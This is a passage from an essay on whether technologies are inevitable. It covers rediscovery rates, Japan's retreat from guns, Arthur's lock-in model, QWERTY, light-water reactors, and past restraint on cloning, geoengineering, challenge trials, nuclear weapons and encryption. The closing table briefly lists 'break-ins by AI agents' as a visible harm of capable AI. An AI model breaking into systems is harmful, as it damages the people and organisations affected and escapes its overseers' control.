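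Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. He estimates separately that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over a decade. Both figures are uncertain because the first assumes a constant annual chance and the second may count some copying as reinvention.

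Important ideas are more likely to be discovered more than once. Proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent annual chance of rediscovery, the chance that everyone misses it for twenty years is 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that major ideas would be found even if their original discoverers missed them, but that many of the smaller ideas that branch off from them might not be. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people look for them.

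That supports Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable, since the importance of full automation is obvious to many people with a lot of money. But it does not support a fixed date. If the original discoverer had not made a discovery, and others had a 10 per cent chance of making it each year, the average wait would still be ten years.

### When two inventions count as the same

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, reached a much higher figure. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rival inventors of each. He found some kind of independent effort for 105 of them (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), at least two people had succeeded or come close.

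The difference between 55 and 38 per cent depends on what Potter counted. His looser definition includes serious attempts that failed and plausible descriptions of devices that nobody built, such as the transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in the 1920s, when the materials to make one work almost certainly did not exist. Potter could not decide whether Gray's telephone was a development effort or only a description. Bell did not transmit intelligible speech until March 1876, so neither document in the famous February coincidence described a telephone that had yet carried a conversation.

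Independence is hard to judge too. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Fame also affects the count, because historians and patent lawyers search much harder for rival inventors of the telephone than for rival inventors of an obscure valve.

Inventions counted as the same can also differ in design. Potter counts Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot as independent inventors of photography, which is reasonable if the invention is a way of fixing an image from a camera. But Daguerre's method produced a single picture on a metal plate, while Talbot's produced a negative from which people could print copies. To predict whether photographs would become cheap and plentiful, someone would have needed to know which method would prevail.

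Multiples can remain even under a strict definition. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of some mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only when someone reached the same result by the same method, and still finds that researchers rediscovered nearly everything on its list. Many of those rediscoveries came decades after the original, so they are better evidence that a discovery will eventually be made than that it will be made at a particular time.

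Potter's sample, like the others, contains only inventions that somebody made. Under the simple Poisson model, an average of about 0.9 would produce his 38 per cent share of multiples among completed inventions, and people would miss about 41 per cent of comparable inventions in the period. His looser figure of 55 per cent implies that they would miss 24 per cent. Neither result is a good estimate of the share missed in the nineteenth century, because the model fails on Merton's data, but even Potter's rates are compatible with people missing a substantial share of possible inventions.

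### What isolated societies invented

Communities cut off from each other provide a better test, because they cannot copy each other. Clancy reviews two modern cases. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to reach enemy countries, and citations to work from the other side fell 85 per cent from their pre-war level. Paper titles on the two sides grew steadily less alike until the war ended.

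Soviet and American mathematics had longer to diverge during the Cold War. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed fields that Americans worked on comparatively little. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, said that a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, after he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. But the arrival of Soviet work does not seem to have transformed American mathematics as a whole, which may mean that the most important results had already reached America or that Americans had found them independently.

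Barnett and colleagues compare two civilizations that were separated for much longer. They write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had developed independently of his own for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities laid out on grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax-collecting bureaucracies and a hereditary nobility. They infer that a given problem often has only one efficient solution.

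The comparison between Spain and the Aztecs is the founders' best evidence, because the two societies shared no journals or market. Their convergence on farming and cities is remarkable and needs an explanation. But the founders picked the similarities after the fact and described them broadly. "Currency" covers both Spanish silver and the cacao beans that Aztecs spent in their markets. And Spain acquired zero from India through the Arab world, so the comparison is really between Mesoamerica and most of Eurasia.

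The order of development also differed. People in the Near East were smelting copper more than a thousand years before they built the first cities. In Mexico, Teotihuacan grew to perhaps 100,000 people and declined before metalworking was established in the west of the country. This counts against the claim that societies acquire technologies in roughly the same order.

The wheel is even harder to reconcile with inevitability. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, which Drago describes as children's toys, but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push barrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

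The llama is a weak example, since it is a small animal and Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps. The wheelbarrow is a better example, although Mesoamericans were not unusual in overlooking it. Europeans had carts for over four thousand years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe in the Middle Ages. Two civilizations therefore had everything they needed for a simple and very useful machine but went without it for a very long time, which contradicts Mechanize's statement that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

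The same invention can transform one society and remain marginal in another because of an old cultural difference. A Chinese printer was using movable type in the 1040s, four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese writing needs thousands of characters, and carved wooden blocks were often cheaper. European printers needed only a few dozen letters and some punctuation, and movable type took over there within decades. A determinist can fairly say that cost explains both outcomes, but the costs differed because of the scripts, which people had inherited from earlier generations who weren't thinking about printing.

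Mechanize's founders also appeal to biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago replies that evolution has many solutions, since spiders have eight eyes and humans have two. Even the eyes in the founders' example differ. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while an octopus has no blind spot.

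### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist might dismiss these cases, arguing that premodern societies tell us little about modern technology. In *No True Scotland*, part of a 2026 series on how differently technological history could have gone, Matthijs Maas examines five ways of deciding which societies count as evidence and finds problems with all of them.

If a real civilization is one with monuments, roads and armies, it is circular to say that all civilizations converged on those things. Lasting works of art are a poor criterion because so much has perished. Maas mentions wooden towers near modern Peshawar, said to have stood 400 to 700 feet high, which lightning repeatedly set on fire. Counting only societies that served their people well would exclude many inventive tyrannies. Counting only those that survived would introduce survivorship bias, and well-equipped states sometimes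 fell to rivals with simpler technology.

The fifth criterion is the most serious. It counts earlier societies only so far as they contributed to the Industrial Revolution, after which capitalism drove technology in a new way. Heilbroner held a version of this view. Later in his career he wrote of an "economic force field" that makes technical change easier to explain under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome. Maas objects that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Most earlier inventions hardly mattered if the decisive cause was cheap coal, but printing mattered a great deal if it was the exchange of ideas. He proposes including all societies and then judging each case on its merits.

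Maas is right that nobody has drawn a clean line, but a blurred one can still be useful. If the claim is that competing firms will automate work, evidence from societies with competing firms counts for more than evidence from Cahokia, a large settlement on the Mississippi that had a hierarchy but no writing. Maas himself grants that we can learn more from recent cases. But a determinist who discounts Cahokia for this reason has to give up the Aztecs as well, because it would be inconsistent to cite their similarities to the Spanish as evidence while dismissing their failure to use the wheel beyond figurines.

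### What could refute the claim

Determinists can still reply that such divergences disappear over longer periods. Mesoamericans might have built carts by 2500 if the Spanish had not arrived, and engineers did eventually learn how Roman concrete worked, after nearly two thousand years. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, and he is right if it sets no time limit. He also points out that the spread of a technology is different from its independent invention. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, so the presence of carts there today is not evidence of what Mexicans would have built on their own. Nearly all societies are now in contact with each other, so they provide almost no new tests of independent invention.

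A more modest version fits the evidence better. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that early accidents can have lasting effects on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major types will probably turn up eventually. One of his reasons is that people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. His argument supports much of the first claim in Mechanize's essay, that certain technologies will arrive, but very little of its claims about when they will arrive and in what form.

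To make even the modest version testable, a determinist would have to say beforehand which technology was due, what its prerequisites were, how long it should take to appear and how similar two versions must be to count as one. The determinist would also need an independent measure of importance, since otherwise they could dismiss anything that people failed to develop as unimportant. The wheelbarrow would do badly on such a test, but aluminium would do well, because Hall and Héroult arrived at the same process within about fifteen years of the first practical industrial dynamos.

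Clancy suggests a larger test that historians could still carry out. They could count how many of the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that did not reach the West during the Cold War had a Western counterpart. If major discoveries are as inevitable as determinists think, the count should be high, and determinists would struggle to explain a count of twenty.

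## How competition and early adoption decide which technologies spread

Inventing something does not guarantee that people will use it. Mesoamerican peoples made wheeled figurines but are not known to have used wheels for transport. Even if an invention was bound to occur, a determinist still has to explain why societies were bound to adopt it. The usual explanation is that states and firms that refuse a powerful technology lose to competitors that accept it. But adoption also depends on who adopts first. An early lead can make a technology hard to displace, which is known as lock-in, and that lead may be an accident.

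### Competition between armies and economies

Dafoe argued that determinism looks more accurate over centuries than over years, and he called the mechanism behind this "military-economic adaptationism". It resembles natural selection. Groups differ in their weapons, tools and institutions for many reasons. Some differences make a group richer or better at fighting, and it then conquers its neighbours or takes their trade. The neighbours who survive copy what beat them. After enough rounds, most groups have the stronger technology, including those that never wanted it. For example, a weaving town that bans power looms has to drop the ban once a neighbouring town that uses them takes its customers.

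Competition favors technologies that make groups more powerful, even if they leave people worse off. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers spread across most of Europe. So if Dafoe is right, competition supports Mechanize's claim that certain technologies will arrive, but it gives no reason to think they will make people better off.

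In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. They find that, over two centuries, adoption was faster when power was spread among more states. This is good statistical evidence that rivalry affects the speed of adoption. It also means that the speed depends on how states arrange their relations, so physics alone does not determine it.

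Selection is weak under several conditions. An isolated society may never meet the rival that would have beaten it. Where competitors are few, one can survive for a long time with inferior equipment, and a single ruler over a whole region may face no competition at all. Rivals can agree to hold back if each can check that the others are doing so. A small advantage may also not matter much, because an army with slightly better rifles can still lose because of bad weather or a bad general.

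The theory also becomes circular if a historian calls a technology stronger only because its users won. The historian needs a measure of strength that does not depend on the outcome, such as a gun's range or the cost of a yard of cloth. Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians can slip into determinism without saying so, and adds that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative. Their belief can spread a weapon even if its advantage is doubtful, since a general who expects a rival's new weapon to be decisive will want it too.

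### Japan's guns

The best-known apparent exception to Dafoe's theory is Japan, which is supposed to have given up firearms in the seventeenth century. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, guns fired with a smouldering cord, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. The country was in the middle of a long civil war between regional lords, the daimyo, and guns spread much as the theory predicts. The Date family gathered 100 gunners for the invasion of Korea in 1592 and 1,200 for the campaign of 1600.

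Tokugawa Ieyasu won Japan's civil war and founded a military government, the shogunate, in 1603. In 1607 the shogunate tried to confine gunmaking to one town, where smiths needed official approval for their orders. It later paid these smiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, to give them less reason to sell in secret. The smiths of Sakai, another gunmaking centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. Flintlocks, which strike their own spark, had reached Japan by 1643 but never spread there.

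In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in a short book that the Japanese had given up guns almost entirely and gone back to the sword. He concluded that people can control technology. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979) objected that a "historical oddity" from a long peace in a closed, feudal country did not necessarily prove this.

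Historians of Japan have since rejected much of this story. Enomoto (2018) sets out their findings in *Giving Up the Gun*, an article named after Perrin's book. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 there were 586. After a revolt in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back. Villagers used guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops. According to Enomoto, lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other.

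The warriors kept their guns too. Galindo García (2026) describes in *Tools and regalia* how firearms became farm tools for commoners and ceremonial objects for the ruling class. Lords displayed them in processions, and schools of marksmanship produced scrolls on shooting as a martial art.

Gun production and improvement did decline, and historians disagree about why. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Peter Lorge's view that the gunpowder revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace", and Alexander Astroth's contrary view that the shogunate deliberately ended it. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a secret works on his own land. He evidently didn't think peace had made guns irrelevant, which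 supports Astroth's view.

Scholars also dispute how much guns had changed Japan in the first place. In Europe, gunpowder weapons developed over several centuries, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. Japan received developed weapons at a known date, and Morillo's *Guns and Government* uses it as a comparison case. If guns had caused the growth of large armies and strong states, those changes should have followed their arrival. The comparison instead suggests that stronger government was the main cause. Dafoe's theory can accommodate this if a combination of weapons and institutions wins, but then it is much harder to say that the weapon determined the outcome.

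In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry took four American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the following year. It could not afford to rearm the country on its own, so it had to let the daimyo, the regional lords, arm themselves. One domain, Chōshū, acquired modern rifles, defeated the shogun's forces in 1866 and helped overthrow the shogunate two years later.

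This history fits Dafoe's account better than Perrin's. Japanese gunmaking stagnated when one government had subdued its rivals and few foreigners could reach the country, and it revived within years of foreign warships arriving. Japan therefore provides little evidence that a state can refuse a decisive weapon while its enemies have it.

But Japan's isolation was partly a choice. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese, restricted the building of ocean-going ships and kept the lords' families in the capital as hostages. These policies weakened competition for more than two hundred years. Geography helped, since a government with strong neighbours across a land border could hardly have done the same.

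### Arthur's model of lock-in

Dafoe's mechanism assumes that competition rewards the stronger technology, but in his 1983 working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how it could reward whichever technology happened to get ahead.

His model has two technologies, A and B, and equal numbers of two kinds of adopter, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. The important assumption is increasing returns, which means that each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers learn from experience, or because users benefit when others use the same technology. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines share it.

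Suppose that adopters value their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Someone who prefers B will then choose A if A is at least three adopters ahead. Here is one run with eight people:

| Arrival | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A |
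| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A |
| 8 | B | 14 | 11 | A |

After the fifth choice, A is three ahead, so even people who prefer B choose A, which widens its lead further. If the same eight people arrive in the opposite order, the first three all prefer B and choose it. B is then three ahead, so the other five choose it too. Only the order of arrival differs, but A wins seven to one in the first run and B wins eight to nil in the second.

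Before lock-in, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, so it follows a random walk that ends when either technology is three ahead. This takes 3², or nine, adopters on average, and about 92 per cent of such markets lock in within the first twenty adopters. If each earlier adopter added only 0.1 instead of 1, a technology would need a lead of 21, and lock-in would take 441 adopters on average. If earlier adopters added nothing, everyone would follow their own taste and the market would settle near an even split, because accidents of timing would average out.

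So far neither technology is better than the other, but a worse one can also win. Suppose everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 6 but gains 2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after them chooses A too. Each person chose the better option available at the time, yet after ten adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 26 if those ten people had chosen it.

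Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that an economy can settle on a path that may not be efficient, cannot be predicted from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and is hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies. Economists were slow to accept this. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote the working paper, Arthur rewrote it 14 times over six years.

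The model leaves out people who understand it and act on that knowledge. A firm that owned B could pay the first few customers to choose it and recover the money later. Businesses do behave like this. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas". The early lead in such a market may reflect strategy and money more than chance, though somebody could still have chosen differently.

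### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed the layout around 1870, and the usual account is that they wanted to stop the typebars of early machines from jamming. Later typewriters did not have this problem, but the layout survived. David argued that employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew QWERTY, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. Retraining a typist also cost more than changing the keys, so manufacturers fitted their machines with the layout typists knew.

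August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard layout in 1936 that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited wartime US Navy experiments that reportedly found the layout so much faster that an employer would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined that evidence in 1990 and found it weak. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. The Navy compared small groups of typists and measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which favored the Dvorak group. In 1956 a government study by Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When Strong then gave further training to a group of QWERTY typists, they improved faster than the Dvorak group. His study was small too, but later ergonomic work that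 Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed also found that Dvorak had at most a modest advantage.

They also pointed out that QWERTY had faced plenty of competition, since early manufacturers sold machines with other layouts and typists raced one another in public contests. In later work they distinguished three situations that people tend to call lock-in. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option that was worth switching to but didn't take it. Only the third is a market failure, and they thought convincing examples were very rare.

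Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument on efficiency. Early VHS videotapes could hold a whole film and early Betamax tapes could not, which mattered to buyers. The older story is still common, however. IIASA, for example, presents QWERTY as inefficient and Betamax as technologically better than VHS, the format that won.

Even if David is wrong about typing speed, he can still be right that early events determined which of several similarly good layouts became standard. That is enough to refute the claim that technology has only one possible form, but it does little to show that such choices matter, because the world would be much the same if everyone typed on a different keyboard.

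### Submarine reactors on land

Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear reactors examines a more important choice. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. In the 1950s, this design had serious alternatives. Canada was developing reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and Britain and France were building gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores.

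Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, needed a compact, dependable reactor for a submarine and chose light water for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, but replaced it after it leaked. The US government wanted a civilian plant quickly, partly for prestige in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It gave Rickover the job, and he adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

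By then American engineers knew far more about light-water reactors than about any alternative. The US government subsidized their export to Europe, and from 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, which lost them money but brought in orders, and each new plant added to the experience with the design. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to light water.

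Cowan doubted that light-water reactors were the best choice for power stations, because compactness matters much less there than in a submarine. He cited engineers who thought that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have done better with equal development. This is difficult to test because those reactors never received it. Liebowitz and Margolis could reasonably ask for proof that choosing light water caused a loss, and Cowan could reply that lock-in prevented the development needed to provide that proof.

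Lock-in was also incomplete. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and sold some abroad, so a country with its own industry and a determined government could stick with a different reactor design.

### What competition leaves open

Rickover chose his reactor for military reasons, under pressure from a rival power, rather than through a chance event like the order of arrivals in Arthur's model. For the electricity industry, though, a submarine's needs were a nearly arbitrary basis for choosing a reactor. Military competition led to the design's selection for submarines, and increasing returns then spread it to commercial power plants, without anyone first having to show that it was the best design for generating electricity.

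Competition limits which technologies early events can lock in. A keyboard that jammed every few words or a reactor that could not run reliably would have failed, whoever bought it first. A much better rival can also displace a locked-in technology. In the eight-person run, A ends up with seven adopters and B with one, but the next person who prefers B would still choose it if an improvement added more than 4 to its value. Real networks usually stop adding much value at some size, so a leader's advantage does not grow for ever. Users can also escape lock-in by switching together. In 1886 railways in the American South changed thousands of miles of track to a near-standard gauge in about two days.

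Competition narrows the range of technologies that can survive, and early events can determine which of the remaining ones spread. The more these technologies differ, the more is left to human choice, which means very little for keyboards and probably a good deal for reactors.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the argument about competition to AI by comparing it with electricity, which had so many uses that it affected military power through the whole economy rather than through one weapon. They argue that such effects are broad, arrive slowly and favour armies with a strong industrial base in the technology. They think AI will plausibly transform armed forces in the same general way. If they are right, a state could not easily do without AI for decades, but a short delay in one system might harm it less than talk of an arms race suggests. However, they wrote before the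 recent rapid gains in AI, and the long delay they found with electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly armies will benefit now.

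## When societies have held a technology back

If competition works as Dafoe describes, societies that refuse a powerful technology should eventually lose to those that accept it. Barnett and colleagues turn this into a prediction about restraint, which means holding back a technology that someone had strong reasons to develop or use. They argue that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to its adopters, governments may delay or regulate it, but attempts to prevent its development will fail. They think the real test is a technology with no good substitute. This excludes nuclear power, which a country can do without because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity.

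The most systematic search for counterexamples is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its researchers look for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. They collect candidates by brainstorming and asking around, then study promising ones, so their work can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. They have published three case studies, on geoengineering, vaccine trials and civilian nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other candidates that they have not yet investigated, including zeppelins and using nuclear explosions in construction.

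Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list, which includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because unbuilt weapons leave few traces and historians may later assume the weapons would never have worked. He has a point, but lists like his can also overcount restraint. One of his entries is a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but villagers and warriors there kept their guns.

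### Cloning people

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that, after 277 attempts, they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. European countries began signing a protocol against human cloning in January 1998, and dozens of countries have since banned it. The United States has no federal law against cloning a child, yet no American clinic is known to have done it. In 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, so human cloning is probably close to feasible.

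Biologists and fertility doctors have held back from cloning humans for almost thirty years. As a result, some infertile couples have gone without a genetically related child, and people who hoped to clone an outstanding physicist have been unable to. Safety is one reason, since most attempts to clone animals fail and many cloned newborns are sick or deformed. Many people also find human cloning repugnant and would oppose it even if it were safe.

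Barnett and colleagues say that cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. They are right that the benefits would be slow to arrive, since a cloned physicist would have to grow up first and might choose another field. Cloning is good evidence that a near-worldwide taboo can last a generation when breaking it would bring little profit, but poor evidence about what would happen if there were a lot of money in it.

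### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering seems to offer much larger gains. In its most discussed form, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as lower solar power output might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

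Scientists proposed the method in 1974 but published very little about it for three decades, because most regarded the subject as taboo. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to test the method outdoors, but neither test had taken place by 2023. Most climate scientists opposed such work, which made it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaigned against the individual experiments.

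Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the case study, thinks governments have held back mainly because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. People oppose the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, and their opposition hinders the research that could show whether it is. Heninger believes the risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. That is a bold judgement about a method that might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and that people might have to keep using for generations.

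The thousand-to-one ratio also exaggerates the temptation, because it compares the whole world's benefit with one actor's costs. No government has yet had to turn down a return that large. AI Impacts estimates a net gain of only about $10 billion a year for a large country already spending money on climate policy. The gain for oil companies looks marginal.

The restraint may also be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy. CleanTechnica (2026), which is hostile to the idea, complains that companies such as Stardust are pursuing it for profit "in the total absence of governance". Public money is funding work on how to govern geoengineering. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026), for instance, has an author supported by Britain's research agency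 ARIA. If customers start paying for cooling, companies will be able to capture some of the benefit, and geoengineering will become a much better test of Mechanize's claim.

### Infecting volunteers with covid

In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease by chance. Societies have only ever partly held these trials back. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* But nobody used one to get the first covid vaccines approved, even though the campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to take part.

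In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates what the United States lost by not using challenge trials to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He assumes that the pandemic cost the country $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million Americans, and spreads those losses evenly over 25 months. On that basis, ending the pandemic two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. When he instead compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, his estimate falls to about 20,000 lives. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated challenge trials would save one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure is exactly eight times the lower one, so the range seems to reflect only uncertainty about the number of months.

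Heninger attributes the restraint to the boards that review the ethics of medical research. People blame a board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone notices if it blocks a trial that would have saved thousands of lives. In the United States, researchers cannot appeal a board's decision to block a trial. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by getting a vaccine out two months earlier, but the board members would have received none of that money.

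The boards may have mattered less than this suggests. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, describes three serious efforts to prepare challenge trials, by Johnson and Johnson, the US National Institutes of Health and a British consortium. Only the British consortium infected anyone, in March 2021. By then the American government had spent heavily on vaccine development, and drug companies had finished ordinary trials before a challenge trial was ready. The ordinary trials also produced better safety data.

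Heninger's own figures support Rosenheck. He says preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months and running it takes two more. If researchers had started in March 2020, they would have had results in January 2021, a month after regulators authorized the first vaccines. His estimate that challenge trials would have saved two months assumes researchers could have finished preparing by July. He could reply that a society more comfortable with challenge trials would have done much of the preparation in advance. Even so, people had a substitute that worked about as fast, so this is a weak example of resisting a huge temptation.

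### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the proper test of whether societies can hold a technology back, because these weapons are orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives. They point out that many countries developed and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread.

Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says they abandoned most of them.

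Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb for about two decades before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It gave up a weapon that might have deterred a Soviet invasion, and has done without it for more than half a century. The bomb was expensive and divided the governing party, and many Swedish planners expected American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan also stopped, under heavy pressure from the United States, which protected them and whose weapons were a partial substitute for their own. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium also takes large industrial plants, which inspectors and spies have a fair chance of finding.

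Restraint failed completely to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but then did rather well at limiting their spread. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years after Hiroshima. But most of the countries that could have followed chose not to. How encouraging this is for AI depends on the kind of danger. If the danger grows with the number of owners, nine owners are much better than twenty-five. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk, and in that case even a record this good would not be enough.

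### Printing, machinery and encryption

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, give three examples of controls that failed. Catholic monarchies tried to restrict printing through licences and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The founders say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

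In each case the authorities already had the technology and intended to keep using it, but wanted to control who else had it or what other people did with it. Catholic kings employed printers, British mills ran the machines that Britain would not export, and American officials protected their own secrets with strong encryption. Controlling an existing technology is harder in one respect than agreeing not to develop one, because outsiders can see that it works and need only copy it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789.

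The controls also lasted longer than this summary suggests. Britain did not fully lift its ban until 1843. The Clipper Chip failed quickly, but the American government restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, so software companies sold weaker versions abroad for years. Printing spread unevenly. The first Muslim-run press in Istanbul published its first book in 1729, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible, although historians dispute whether the sultans had banned printing or there was little demand.

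Encryption is still a worrying precedent, because a trained AI model is also a file that people can copy. Controlling a model after it leaks may be as hopeless as controlling encryption software was. Controlling the training of new models is a different problem, because training the most capable ones requires enormous data centres.

### Conditions that make restraint easier

A few conditions recur in the work of AI Impacts and Maas, and the table compares the cases on each of them.

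| Case | Substitute | Who could do it | Detection | Visible harm | Private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Sick and deformed animals | Small and slow |
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Large countries, perhaps some firms | Easy at full scale | None yet | Small so far |
| Covid challenge trials | Fast ordinary trials | A few companies and institutes | Easy | Past abuse of patients | Billions within months |
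| Nuclear weapons | An ally's weapons, in part | A few dozen states | Fairly easy | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Large, within years |
| Encryption | None | Anyone with a computer | Hard | Little | Large and immediate |
| The most capable AI | None as general | A few companies | Data centres are easy to see, their use is not | Break-ins by AI agents | Large and immediate |

Encryption, the clearest failure, differs from the successes in almost every column, so we cannot tell from these cases which condition matters most. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to question its case studies is that nobody knows who could have captured the value, which leaves open how much anyone was tempted by private gain.

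It is also hard to tell whether visible harm causes later restraint or just gives people who already object a memorable example. Opponents of challenge trials, for instance, still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But the scandals of that period did lead Congress to pass the 1974 law that created the review boards.

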